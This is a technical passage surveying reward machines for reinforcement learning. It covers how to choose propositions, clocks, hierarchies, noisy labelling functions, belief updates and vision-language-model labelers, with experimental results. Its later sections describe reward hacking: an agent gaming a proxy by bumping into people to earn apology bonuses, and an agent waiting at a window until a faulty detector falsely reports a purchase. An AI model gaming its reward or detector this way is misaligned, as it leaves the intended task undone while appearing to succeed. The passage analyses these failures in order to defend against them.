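"At home" describes a state, and "enters the house" describes an event. Nora is already at home when the trip begins, which causes problems under definitions that also label the starting state, such as the one in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026). Under that definition, ◇(at home) is true before she moves, so an agent could collect the reward for going home without leaving. The strict formula, which forbids being at home until the purchase, is false from the start. Using "enters the house" avoids both problems.

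Events have the opposite weakness. A machine misses an event if its current state has no transition for it, as the single-order machine missed the early withdrawal. A machine can derive some events from states. For example, the agent enters the house when "at home" is false at one step and true at the next. Remembering the previous value at most doubles the number of machine states. This doesn't work for every event, since buying and stealing both change "holds medicine" from false to true.

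A fuller list of facts may be enough. Varricchione and colleagues label states with facts such as "has wood" and treat "get wood" as an abstract action that makes the fact true. In the same style, these are the labels at the pharmacy:

| Agent | Just before it gets the medicine | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | prescription, money | medicine |
| thief who went to the clinic and the bank | prescription, money | prescription, money, medicine |
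| thief who came straight from home | nothing | medicine |

All three differ, although none of the facts is about payment. On the street of ten squares, money can disappear at the pharmacy only through a purchase. If the agent could lose its purse, we could no longer infer from missing money that it had paid.

### Coarse and fine propositions

A reasonable set of propositions includes whatever the pairs require, plus a few intermediate events to guide learning. With only one proposition, "completes the errand properly", the labelling function would have to recognise the whole story, and the agent would get one reward at the end. Propositions for every door, counter and handshake would tie the agent to one way of doing the errand. For example, if "stands at the counter" is a required event, an agent that uses the pharmacy's drive-through window fails.

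The right level also depends on how many tasks share the vocabulary. Krug and Neider point out that a labelling function has to be general enough for many tasks yet specific enough for each. Designers either keep extending it or try to foresee every task from the start.

Each added proposition doubles the number of possible labels, so five propositions give 32 labels, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Writing formulas on the arrows keeps much of this growth out of the machine. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to touch a red ball and then a green one, in a world with six colours. A machine with formulas needs two arrows, "red" and "green". A machine with a separate arrow for every label needs 64, because 32 of the 64 possible labels contain red and 32 contain green. Three earlier methods that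 learn machines with a separate arrow for every label did poorly in this world.

Formulas do not reduce the number of sensors needed. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) assumes one sensor for each proposition. If each sensor is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all the propositions are labelled correctly at 95% of steps with five sensors, but at only 82% with twenty.

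### One object or any object of a kind

If a story says Nora takes "the bus", any bus into town will do, but if it says she waters "the plants", she has to water all of them. Ordinary propositions name single objects, so a reward machine for six plants needs 2⁶ = 64 states to track which ones she has watered.

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order formulas on the arrows instead. These can express "some object of this kind" (∃) or "every object of this kind" (∀), so either condition takes one arrow. To evaluate ∀, the machine stores the labels that have occurred since it entered its current state. The policy needs this information too, so *FORM* gives the agent an extra bit for each object. The machine is much smaller, but the agent still has to deal with 64 combinations.

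They tested the method on a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints, where a program had to learn the machine as well as the policy.

| Task | Result compared with ordinary propositions |
|---|---|
| visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | both found the right machine; the first-order agents learned faster |
| visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and avoid lava | about the same, with equally many machine states |
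| visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, number 7 and then the goal | the ordinary method timed out; the first-order method did as well as a handwritten machine |

A machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also helped agents learn faster in grids with four and six. The advantage therefore depends on whether the task involves groups of objects. Krug and Neider object that the test worlds were small and discrete, and that the method cannot find numerical limits by itself, such as how close to the counter counts as "at the counter". "All" also covers only objects that have labels. If the detector has no label for the plant on the balcony, the machine will advance while that plant is still dry.

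### Events that nobody mentions

Many people would say that Nora "picked up her medicine" and leave out the payment, because everybody pays. A vocabulary taken only from their words would include "holds medicine" but no proposition for paying, which is the case the proof covers.

A designer cannot add a proposition for everything that storytellers take for granted. The story also leaves out that Nora opened the pharmacy door and that she did not hit the pharmacist. Many of these details need no proposition because the environment already enforces them. For example, the agent cannot enter the pharmacy without going through the door. An omitted event needs a proposition if the agent can skip it and the storyteller would mind.

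In a small world, the designer can find these events by going through the agent's actions instead of the text. Of the eight actions on the street, only taking the medicine without paying would shock a storyteller. This doesn't work for a robot arm, because a single motor command is neither right nor wrong. In that case, the designer has to watch what partly trained agents do, show the surprising episodes to the storytellers, and add propositions for whatever they object to.

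### Clocks for story time

Even with well-chosen propositions, a formula can use the wrong time scale. For example, no agent on the street can satisfy ◇(p ∧ ○m), because ○ refers to the next primitive step and m cannot hold that soon after p. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi solve this with a clock in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. After each primitive step, the labels so far determine whether the clock ticks, and the task formula applies only to the labels at the ticks.

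Suppose time advances one step only when p, m, b or r is true. Nora's thirty labels then shrink to {p}, {m}, {b}, {r}, and ◇(p ∧ ○m) becomes true. The formula now means that the withdrawal is the next story event after the prescription.

A clock can also have memory. In that case it is a finite automaton with its own state c, a transition function δ_c and an output θ_c that is 1 for a tick and 0 otherwise. De Giacomo and colleagues combine it with a reward machine by using pairs (c, u) as states. For each label σ:

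- The clock moves from c to δ_c(c, σ).
- If θ_c(c, σ) = 0, the task stays in u and the reward is 0.
- If θ_c(c, σ) = 1, the task moves to δᵤ(u, σ) and the reward is δᵣ(u, σ).

The combined machine provably gives the same rewards as a task machine that reads only the labels at the ticks. Its number of states is at most the product of the two sizes, and standard learning algorithms work with it as with any other reward machine.

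For example, a clock that ticks when the agent goes through a door needs two states, "indoors" and "outdoors". Combining it with the seven-state machine for Nora's errand gives at most 14 states. In Nora's episode, the clock ticks eight times, at steps 1, 5, 8, 11, 13, 18, 20 and 30.

If the propositions were events, the task machine would miss the prescription, the withdrawal and the purchase with this clock. It would also miss a theft. For example, Nora gets the prescription at step 7, but the next tick comes at step 8, when p is no longer true. Lasting facts such as "has a prescription" avoid this problem because they are still in the label when the agent comes out of the door. For prohibitions, either the clock must tick at every violation, or the violation must leave behind a fact that lasts until the next tick.

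De Giacomo and colleagues also allow the clock and the task to be LTLf formulas. If the clock ticks whenever q is true, the short formula ○p requires p at the second tick. The same condition without a clock is

¬q U (q ∧ ○(¬q U (p ∧ q)))

The paper proves that an LTLf formula with an LTLf clock can always be rewritten without the clock, but the general procedure for doing so can increase the formula's size by four successive exponentials. The paper is theoretical and includes no trained agents, so it doesn't show how much clocks help in learning.

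### Machines that call other machines

A designer may want coarse events in one place and fine ones in another. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' hierarchies, an arrow can call a second machine, which runs until it reaches its accepting state and then returns control. A machine cannot call itself, even indirectly. "Buy the medicine" could be a small machine made of finer events, and the machines for Nora's errand and for a story about shopping for a neighbour could both call it.

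Every hierarchy of reward machines has an equivalent ordinary reward machine, so a hierarchy cannot distinguish episodes with the same label trace. A hierarchy can be much smaller, though, because the ordinary machine can have exponentially more states as the calls become more deeply nested.

This mattered in experiments on a crafting grid. With handwritten machines, agents did about equally well with hierarchies and ordinary machines on the simplest of three tasks, but learned the harder ones faster with hierarchies. The difference was greater when a program had to learn the machines. For the simple task, the program learned the hierarchy in 1.5 seconds and the ordinary machine in 3.2 seconds. For three harder tasks, it learned the hierarchies in a few minutes at most, but learning a useful ordinary machine was not feasible. A large library of machines also slows learning. When the researchers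 gave the program only the machines it needed, learning on the grid was five to seven times faster.

### Motive, sincerity and kindness

Suppose that in one version of a story, Nora buys medicine for her neighbour because he is ill, and in another, because she hopes to inherit his house. She visits the same buildings and pays the same price in both. If the states and actions are the same at every step, the labels are too. Adding propositions cannot distinguish the two versions, because the episode contains no information about her motive.

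Evidence of a motive may come from other episodes, such as what Nora does after the neighbour changes his will. A designer could build such situations into the training, but each would only test more behaviour. Designers usually use a detectable stand-in instead, such as "returns the extra change" for honesty or "apologises" for being sorry.

There are good reasons to use stand-ins. Stories mostly show kindness through what people do, like carrying a bag or waiting with somebody who is frightened. Anyone can inspect a proposition such as "returns the extra change" and argue about whether it belongs in the reward. If the reward leaves kindness out altogether, the agent will take the fastest route, however unkind. Some stand-ins are also part of the trait they represent. At a pharmacy, for example, paying is most of what honesty requires.

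The case against stand-ins is that they match the value in stories because the characters are not rewarded for them, whereas training favours the easiest way to make the proposition true. An agent that barges through a crowd saying "sorry" satisfies the formula □(bumps into somebody → ◇apologises). If every apology earns a bonus, the agent does even better by bumping into more people. The designer can penalise the bumping, but then the penalty protects the crowd and the apology adds little.

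A stand-in is therefore safer when the act is part of the value than when it is only a sign of it. The pairs can also help the designer list unkind ways of making the proposition true. If there are many, it is better to leave the value out of the machine and ask people to judge finished episodes. Even if there are few, the proposition should be named for what the detector finds, such as "returns the extra change" rather than "is honest", so that readers don't assume it detects more than that.

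### Learning the machine from experience

Most methods that learn reward machines from an agent's episodes need the propositions in advance. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns a machine and a policy together from labels and rewards. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses indirect supervision to train a neural network as the labelling function. The table compares these with the other methods.

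| Method | What it learns | What somebody still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* | machine and policy | propositions and a labelling function |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | hierarchy of machines and policies | propositions, a labelling function and the level of each task |
| Parać and colleagues | machine and policy, despite noisy labels | propositions and a sensor for each, with known error rates |
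| Ardon and colleagues | first-order machine and policies | labels that give each object and its kind |
| *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* | labelling function | a finite set of symbols |
| Krug and Neider | machine with conditions on the environment's state, and policy | the possible conditions, or templates for them |
| Shehab and colleagues | labelling function and machine | a model of the environment, an expert's policy and a limit on the number of machine states |

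Several of these methods learn from rewards or markers of success and failure that the environment provides. A designer who starts from a story has neither, but could ask people to mark finished episodes as good or bad. Those marks would also reveal missing propositions. If people accept one episode and reject another with the same label trace, no reward machine over those labels can match both marks. A method built for noisy labels may hide this problem, because it can treat one of the episodes as a detection error.

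Experience also leaves parts of the machine undetermined. *Joint Inference* notes that several machines can encode the same reward and differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces. If pharmacists in the training environment always require a prescription, for example, the learned machine might reward a purchase without one, and nobody would notice until the agent met a pharmacist who didn't require it.

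Shehab and colleagues come closest to learning the propositions. They look for pairs of histories that end in the same environment state but after which the expert acts differently. The reward machine must be in a different state after each history, so the two histories must be labelled differently. This is like the check on pairs, but it uses the expert's behaviour instead of a storyteller's judgment. A solver then searches for labels and transitions that put the machine in different states for every such pair.

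They prove that considering histories of length |S| × u² is enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the limit on machine states. For the street, with 112 environment states and a limit of seven machine states, that is 5,488 steps. The method also requires knowing how the expert would act after each of these histories, but a story describes only one. Their demonstrations use grid worlds. The labels the solver finds are unnamed numbers, so a person still has to work out which of them, if any, means "has paid".

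## Detecting the propositions while the agent acts

On the street of ten squares, a short program can label every step exactly because it can look up where the agent is, what it carries and what it has just done. A robot with a camera has only images, so its labelling function must infer from them whether "buys the medicine" has just become true, and it will sometimes be wrong. A reward machine processes wrong labels the same way as correct ones, so it may give a reward for an event that never happened or fail to register one that did.

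### Four sources of labels

The common sources of a labelling function differ mainly in what somebody has to supply.

| Source | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| hand-written code | access to the simulator's internal state, and a programmer | hard to write for camera images |
| code written by a language model | the environment's source code, and somebody to check the result | a wrong test can look plausible |
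| a classifier trained on examples | episodes with a label for every step | may fail in situations that the examples lack |
| a vision-language model asked about each image | a question for each proposition, and some labelled episodes to measure its errors | slow, and much better at some propositions than others |

ARM-FM, where GPT-4o wrote the labelling programs, belongs in the second row.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the researchers trained a neural network classifier on labelled episodes to recognise each proposition separately. They then gave the agent a reward machine it had never seen, which ran on the classifier's labels and supplied the only reward. They tested this in two worlds. GeoGrid is a grid of coloured triangles and circles, and its 5,000 training episodes came from an agent moving at random. DrawerWorld has a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. For its 350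 episodes, the researchers steered the arm by hand, touching at most one box in each.

For comparison, they trained another network on the same episodes to predict each whole task's reward directly. The table shows total reward according to the true labels, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Best training episode | Classifier and reward machine | Whole-task reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: visit three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
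| GeoGrid: repeat that sequence | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| GeoGrid: visit all six objects in colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| GeoGrid: visit three colours in order, avoid triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| DrawerWorld: hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| DrawerWorld: pick up three boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DrawerWorld: reveal the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent learned to pick up three boxes in order every time, even though no training episode contained that sequence. The reward machine supplied the order, so the classifier only had to recognize a lifted box. The full method also estimates how close the agent is to making each proposition true and uses these estimates for potential-based shaping. With labels alone, the robot-arm agents scored 0 on all three DrawerWorld tasks, because random movements almost never lift a box.

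Hand-written code labelled the training episodes. The experiment shows that a few hundred labelled episodes can be enough, but it doesn't test labels from people, which the paper suggests as an alternative. The classifier also labels each state without using the action or the previous state. As the pharmacy example showed, a single state is not always enough to tell buying from stealing.

### Small error rates in long episodes

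Two rates measure a detector's errors. The true-positive rate is how often the detector reports the proposition when the proposition is true, and the false-positive rate is how often it does so when the proposition is false.

Suppose a detector for theft has a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it raises no false alarm in n steps is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

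1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of at least one false detection of theft is 45% over the 30 steps of Nora's errand, 64% over 50 steps and 98% over 200. Any detected theft leads to "fail", so an honest agent would fail the errand in almost half its episodes. To keep the risk below 5% over 50 steps, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per step.

Missed events add up more slowly, because there are fewer events than steps. If the detector catches each of Nora's four events 90% of the time, it catches all four in 66% of honest episodes. In the rest, the machine gets stuck, and the agent has to repeat an event to advance it.

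A detector can have high overall accuracy despite these problems. In a thirty-step episode with one purchase, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% labels about 98% of steps correctly. But on average it produces 0.95 correct reports per episode and 29 × 0.02 = 0.58 false ones, so 38% of its reports are wrong. A detector that never reported anything would be right at 97% of steps. Parać and colleagues therefore describe the noise in their experiments by the probability that a report is correct, which accounts for how rare the event is.

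The 64% depends on independent errors, and real detectors often repeat their mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. One square contains pyrite, but the robot gives it a 60% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats each dig there as an independent 60% chance of getting gold, three digs raise its belief that it has gold to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, even though the second and third digs provide no new information.

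Correlated errors can make the 64% too high or too low for a particular agent. If a detector is wrong only in front of one shop window, an agent that never passes the window has no false alarms, while an agent that waits there has many.

### A belief over machine states

The simplest way to use an imperfect detector is to treat every label it outputs as true. Li and colleagues point out that an error then carries over to every later step, because the machine computes each state from the one before. The agent can instead keep a belief over machine states, a probability for each state the machine might be in.

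After each step, the agent updates this belief from the detected label. Suppose the machine was in state u. The true label L occurs with probability P(L | u) and moves the machine to δᵤ(u, L). The detector then turns the true label into the detected label L̂ with probability P(L̂ | L). Multiplying these probabilities gives a weight for each possible route, and adding up the routes that end in the same state gives the new belief:

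B′(u′) = (1/Z) × Σ B(u) × P(L | u) × P(L̂ | L), summed over all u and L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′

Z is the sum of all the weights, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the detector's errors on different propositions are independent, P(L̂ | L) is a product with one factor per proposition. For a true proposition, the factor is the true-positive rate if the detector reports it and one minus that rate if the detector misses it. The factor for a false proposition uses the false-positive rate in the same way.

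Suppose a camera supplies the labels for Nora's errand, and the agent is at the pharmacy counter. The reading at the clinic was doubtful, so the belief is 0.8 in u₃ (prescription and money) and 0.2 in u₂ (money only). The detector now reports b, "buys the medicine". Its true-positive rate is 0.9 and its false-positive rate 0.02. In u₃ the chance of a purchase at any one step is 0.05, and in u₂ it is zero because the pharmacist would refuse. No other proposition can change at this step. (All these figures are invented.)

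| What may have happened | Calculation | Weight | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| still in u₂, false report | 0.2 × 1 × 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.07 |
| still in u₃, false report | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.02 | 0.0152 | 0.28 |
| moved from u₃ to u₄, real purchase | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.0360 | 0.65 |

The weights sum to 0.0552, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The agent is now 65% sure that it has bought the medicine. It is also more confident that it has the prescription, since the probability of u₂ has fallen from 0.2 to 0.07. The agent can't buy the medicine without a prescription, so a reported purchase is evidence that the clinic visit succeeded.

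Li and colleagues describe a simpler update, independent belief updating, which calculates the probability of each label and then applies it equally to every machine state. Parać and colleagues' version uses Bayes' rule to calculate that probability from each sensor's error rates and the event's overall frequency. With the same figures, the probability that the report is correct is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019) ≈ 0.70. The new belief is 0.20 in u₂, 0.24 in u₃ and 0.56 in u₄, so the doubt about the prescription is unchanged. Parać and Ardon introduced the version in the table, where the probability of each label depends on the machine state.

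Both updates mishandle the mining robot's repeated digs because they treat errors at different steps as independent. Li and colleagues' third method uses a model that predicts the machine state directly from everything the agent has observed, so it can learn that a second dig in the same square adds no new evidence.

Parać and colleagues tested independent updating on three tasks in the office grid. In their main tests, only the sensors for the first event were noisy. Agents with handwritten machines learned all three tasks even when half of the noisy reports were wrong, although they needed more training as noise increased. Agents that also had to learn the machine often performed as well, but they struggled with the hardest task at the two highest noise levels. When every sensor was noisy, the method became unreliable once fewer than about 75% of reports were correct.

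They also compared beliefs over machine states with a threshold, which counts a proposition as true if its probability is high enough. When 80% of reports were correct, a threshold of 0.7 worked well because it accepted every report. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every report, and the agents learned nothing. A threshold doesn't require a belief over machine states, but the designer has to know the noise level to set it.

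Rewards also have to depend on the belief. For shaping, Parać and colleagues average the potentials of the machine states, weighted by each state's probability. This cut training time substantially, and it helped more when there was more noise. As printed, their formula gives the failure state a potential of minus infinity, so even a 1% belief in failure would make the reward infinitely negative. Anyone who reuses the formula needs to give the failure state a finite potential.

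Parac and Ardon set the main reward to the change in the expected total. Suppose the purchase earns a reward of 1. In the table above, the expected total rises from 0 to 0.65, so the agent receives 0.65. If later evidence lowers the probability of a purchase to 0.30, the agent loses 0.35. When the belief is certain, the main reward equals the machine's ordinary reward.

### A vision-language model as the labelling function

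Parac and Ardon's system, RM-VLM, combines such a belief with labels from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They used Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, to write the reward machines from one-sentence commands and label the images.

To label an episode, the model receives a description of the scene, a question such as "Is the drawer open?", one example image for each answer, and frames from the episode. Momentary events need a different question. In a 3D room where the agent picks up boxes and balls, the model identifies the frame in which an object disappears, and a program matches that frame to the nearest pick-up action. Asking the model at every step of training would be too slow, so a small neural network learns to imitate its labels.

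In a separate test, the researchers had the model write a machine ten times for each of twelve tasks and compared the results with machines written by experts. They counted two machines as equivalent if both accepted the same shortest label sequences, up to fifteen labels long.

| What the model received | What it had to write | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| the command only | propositions, then a small machine for each independent subgoal | 114 of 120 |
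| the command and the experts' propositions | a small machine for each independent subgoal | 120 of 120 |
| the command and the experts' propositions | one machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

The six failures in the first row were malformed machines, for example with two arrows that could apply at once. The model failed every time it had to write one machine for the whole task on three robot tasks whose subgoals can happen in any order, such as opening a drawer and a window. Many pairs of story events can also happen in either order, so a designer should ask for small machines and let a program combine them.

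The agents trained with the experts' propositions and machines, so these results don't show how well agents would learn from the machines the model wrote. An equivalent machine should give similar results if the labels are equally good, but the model sometimes chose different propositions from the experts, and nobody measured how accurately it could detect them.

In the main tests, the agents learned from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. Parac and Ardon compared RM-VLM with three methods that use no reward machine:

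- *Imitation* copies the behaviour in the recorded episodes.
- *Progress judge* asks the same vision-language model what percentage of the whole task is complete in each frame. The frames are in random order, because such models tend to give later frames higher scores.
- *Success judge* shows the model the frames in order and asks when the whole task was first complete.

The table gives success rates averaged over five runs. For the repeated sequence, it gives the number of completed rounds compared with an agent that had true labels.

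| Task | Imitation | Progress judge | Success judge | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grid (GeoGrid)* | | | | |
| red, green and blue triangle in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| the same sequence, repeated | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| all six objects in colour order | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| three colours in order, no triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| *Robot arm (OGBench-Scene)* | | | | |
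| open the drawer and the window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| close both, then lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| *3D room (MiniWorld-Pickup)* | | | | |
| pick up red, green and blue box in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| pick up all six objects in colour order | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
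| pick up three balls in order, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| pick up a ball, a box and another ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

Adding estimates of progress towards the next event sped up early learning on some grid tasks but made little difference to the final results. In a separate test where agents learned by acting in the grid, those with labels from the vision-language model did as well as those using *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* with true labels.

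The labels in the grid and the 3D room were nearly perfect. In the 3D room, agents given the true labels scored about the same as RM-VLM. The robot scenes were harder to label.

| Proposition | Steps where it is true | Labels that are correct | Reports that are correct | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
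| drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |
| cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

The labels for "window fully open" were less accurate than always answering "no", which would have been right 63.9% of the time. The agent still opened the drawer and the window in 98% of its test episodes. One likely reason is that both have to be unlocked first, and the model detects unlocking well, so the agent got reliable guidance for part of the task.

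### What the belief contributed

To see how much the belief helped, Parac and Ardon replaced it with simpler tracking. They also added artificial errors in the grid by flipping each true label with a fixed probability.

| Test | Every label treated as true | Independent updating | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| close both, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
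| put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| six objects in colour order, 2% flipped | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | – |
| six objects in colour order, 5% flipped | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | – |
| three colours, no triangles, 2% flipped | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | – |
| three colours, no triangles, 5% flipped | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 | – |

Keeping a belief did not always help by itself. With flipped labels, independent updating beat treating every label as true on the three-colour task but was far worse on the six-object task. Independent updating was also no better on the robot tasks. The full belief did better than both because it used knowledge about the world. For example, every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably an error. In Parac and Ardon's worked example, such a report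 gives a 94% probability that the agent has not reached a red object, while "red" and "circle" together give an 84% probability that it has.

The robot rows exaggerate the benefit of the belief update because the machines for the full belief had extra states, for steps such as unlocking the drawer, that the machines for the two simpler methods lacked. In the grid, all methods used the same machine, so the rows with flipped labels are a fairer comparison. However, the artificial errors were independent, as the update assumes.

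The flipped labels also show how errors add up. With 2% of labels flipped and every label treated as correct, the machine ended up in the wrong state in 46% of episodes on the six-object task and 37% on the other task.

Faulty labels lowered performance most on Close+Lock, the task of closing and locking the drawer and window. RM-VLM reached 0.53, against 0.97 with true labels. Close+Lock is the only task that requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. But another learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same faulty labels, so the result also depends on how sensitive the learner is to errors. That algorithm did worse than the original one on both cube tasks.

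The update also needs the detector's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimated from episodes with true labels. A rough estimate may be enough. On the six-object task with 5% of labels flipped, the agent's success rate was 0.54 when the assumed error rate was half the true one, about the same as with the correct error rate. When the assumed error rate was twice the true one, the success rate was 0.00 because the belief became too spread out to guide learning. On this evidence, underestimating the error rate is safer than overestimating it.

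### Judging one event or the whole task

Comparing RM-VLM with the progress and success judges is the most direct test of whether splitting a task into events helps. All three methods used the same vision-language model, and RM-VLM outperformed the other two on all twelve tasks, often by a wide margin.

A smaller test in the grid suggests why. Parac and Ardon scored how well the model's progress estimates followed the true order of steps in 200 ideal episodes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

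| Task | Method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| reach a red object or a triangle | one question about the whole task | 0.93 |
| reach a red object or a triangle | a question for each alternative | 0.94 |
| reach a triangle, then a circle | one question about the whole task | 0.54 |
| reach a triangle, then a circle | the same, with visited objects marked in yellow | 0.88 |
| reach a triangle, then a circle | the episode split where the agent reaches the triangle | 0.99 |

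Splitting "red or triangle" into two questions made almost no difference. The model did poorly on a task with two events in order because it received the frames in random order, and a single picture did not show whether the agent had already visited the triangle. Adding a yellow mark to record past visits solved most of the problem. The reward machine therefore mainly contributes memory, which the pharmacy errand also needs.

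RM-VLM has some advantages in this comparison that are unrelated to splitting the task. Experts wrote its propositions and machines, and it used labelled episodes to measure the detector's errors. The judges received only the command and a description of the scene. The success judge also gave a reward only at the end of the task, so its agents had less guidance. A fairer comparison would also give the judges the experts' list of events.

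The tests leave open whether the system could extract events and their order from a story, because the commands were single sentences such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box". One medium-sized model did all the judging. A stronger model might track earlier events in an episode well enough to judge the whole task, which would reduce the advantage of a reward machine.

### Agents that exploit detection errors

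A detector's error rate measured before training can greatly underestimate its error rate once the agent starts learning. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, even when the detector triggered the reward by mistake.

Suppose the detector for b makes errors only when the agent stands outside the bank, where a reflection in the window makes it report a purchase at 30% of steps. An untrained agent spends one step in fifteen there, so the measured error rate is only 2%. But an agent that has its prescription and money can wait at the window until the detector reports a purchase, then go home for the reward of 10. If every label counts as true and γ = 0.95, this strategy has an expected return of about 3.38, compared with 2.26 for Nora's thirty-step errand, so the agent will learn to wait at the window and never buy the medicine.

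*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) compared a whole-task reward model with separate propositions in DrawerWorld. Agents trained with the whole-task model earned high rewards from it but almost none under the true labels. Agents using separate propositions earned high rewards under the true labels on most tasks, so they had little success, if any, in exploiting their classifier. This is encouraging, but the two methods also differed in how they guided the agent between events, and the tests covered only seven tasks.

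RM-VLM's results provide little evidence about this danger. In the main tests, the agents learned from recorded episodes, so they could not search for new labeling mistakes. Agents in the grid could, but the small network that supplied their labels was almost always right.

Several of the methods above also defend against false reports. Requiring earlier events, for example, makes a single false report less harmful. If the machine has to register an unlocked drawer before an open one, a mistaken "drawer open" cannot complete the task alone. In the pharmacy example, this requirement would stop a false report from completing the task for an agent that skipped the clinic and the bank, but not for one that already had its prescription and money.

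A belief over machine states reduces the reward for a doubtful report. If the belief starts with full certainty in u₃ and the rates are those from the worked update, the first false report at the window raises the probability of u₄ to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.83. The agent would still gain a lot, because the update uses a 2% error rate when the true rate at the window is 30%. Letting the chance of a purchase depend on the agent's location as well as the machine state would solve this particular problem, since nobody can buy medicine outside the bank.

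Li and colleagues give their agents the true rewards during training and use the detector only to estimate the machine's state. A false report can still mislead an agent, but it doesn't produce a reward. This works if the designer has better information during training than the agent will have later, for example from extra sensors in a laboratory. Parać and colleagues similarly assume that their agents always know whether an episode ended in success or failure.

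When no true reward is available, the designer can label a sample of the agent's latest episodes by hand and compare those labels with the detector's. If the reward computed from the detector's labels keeps rising but the reward computed from the hand labels does not, the agent has probably found a mistake in the detector. Adding the hand-labeled episodes to the detector's training data corrects that mistake, but the designer has to keep checking because the agent may find another.
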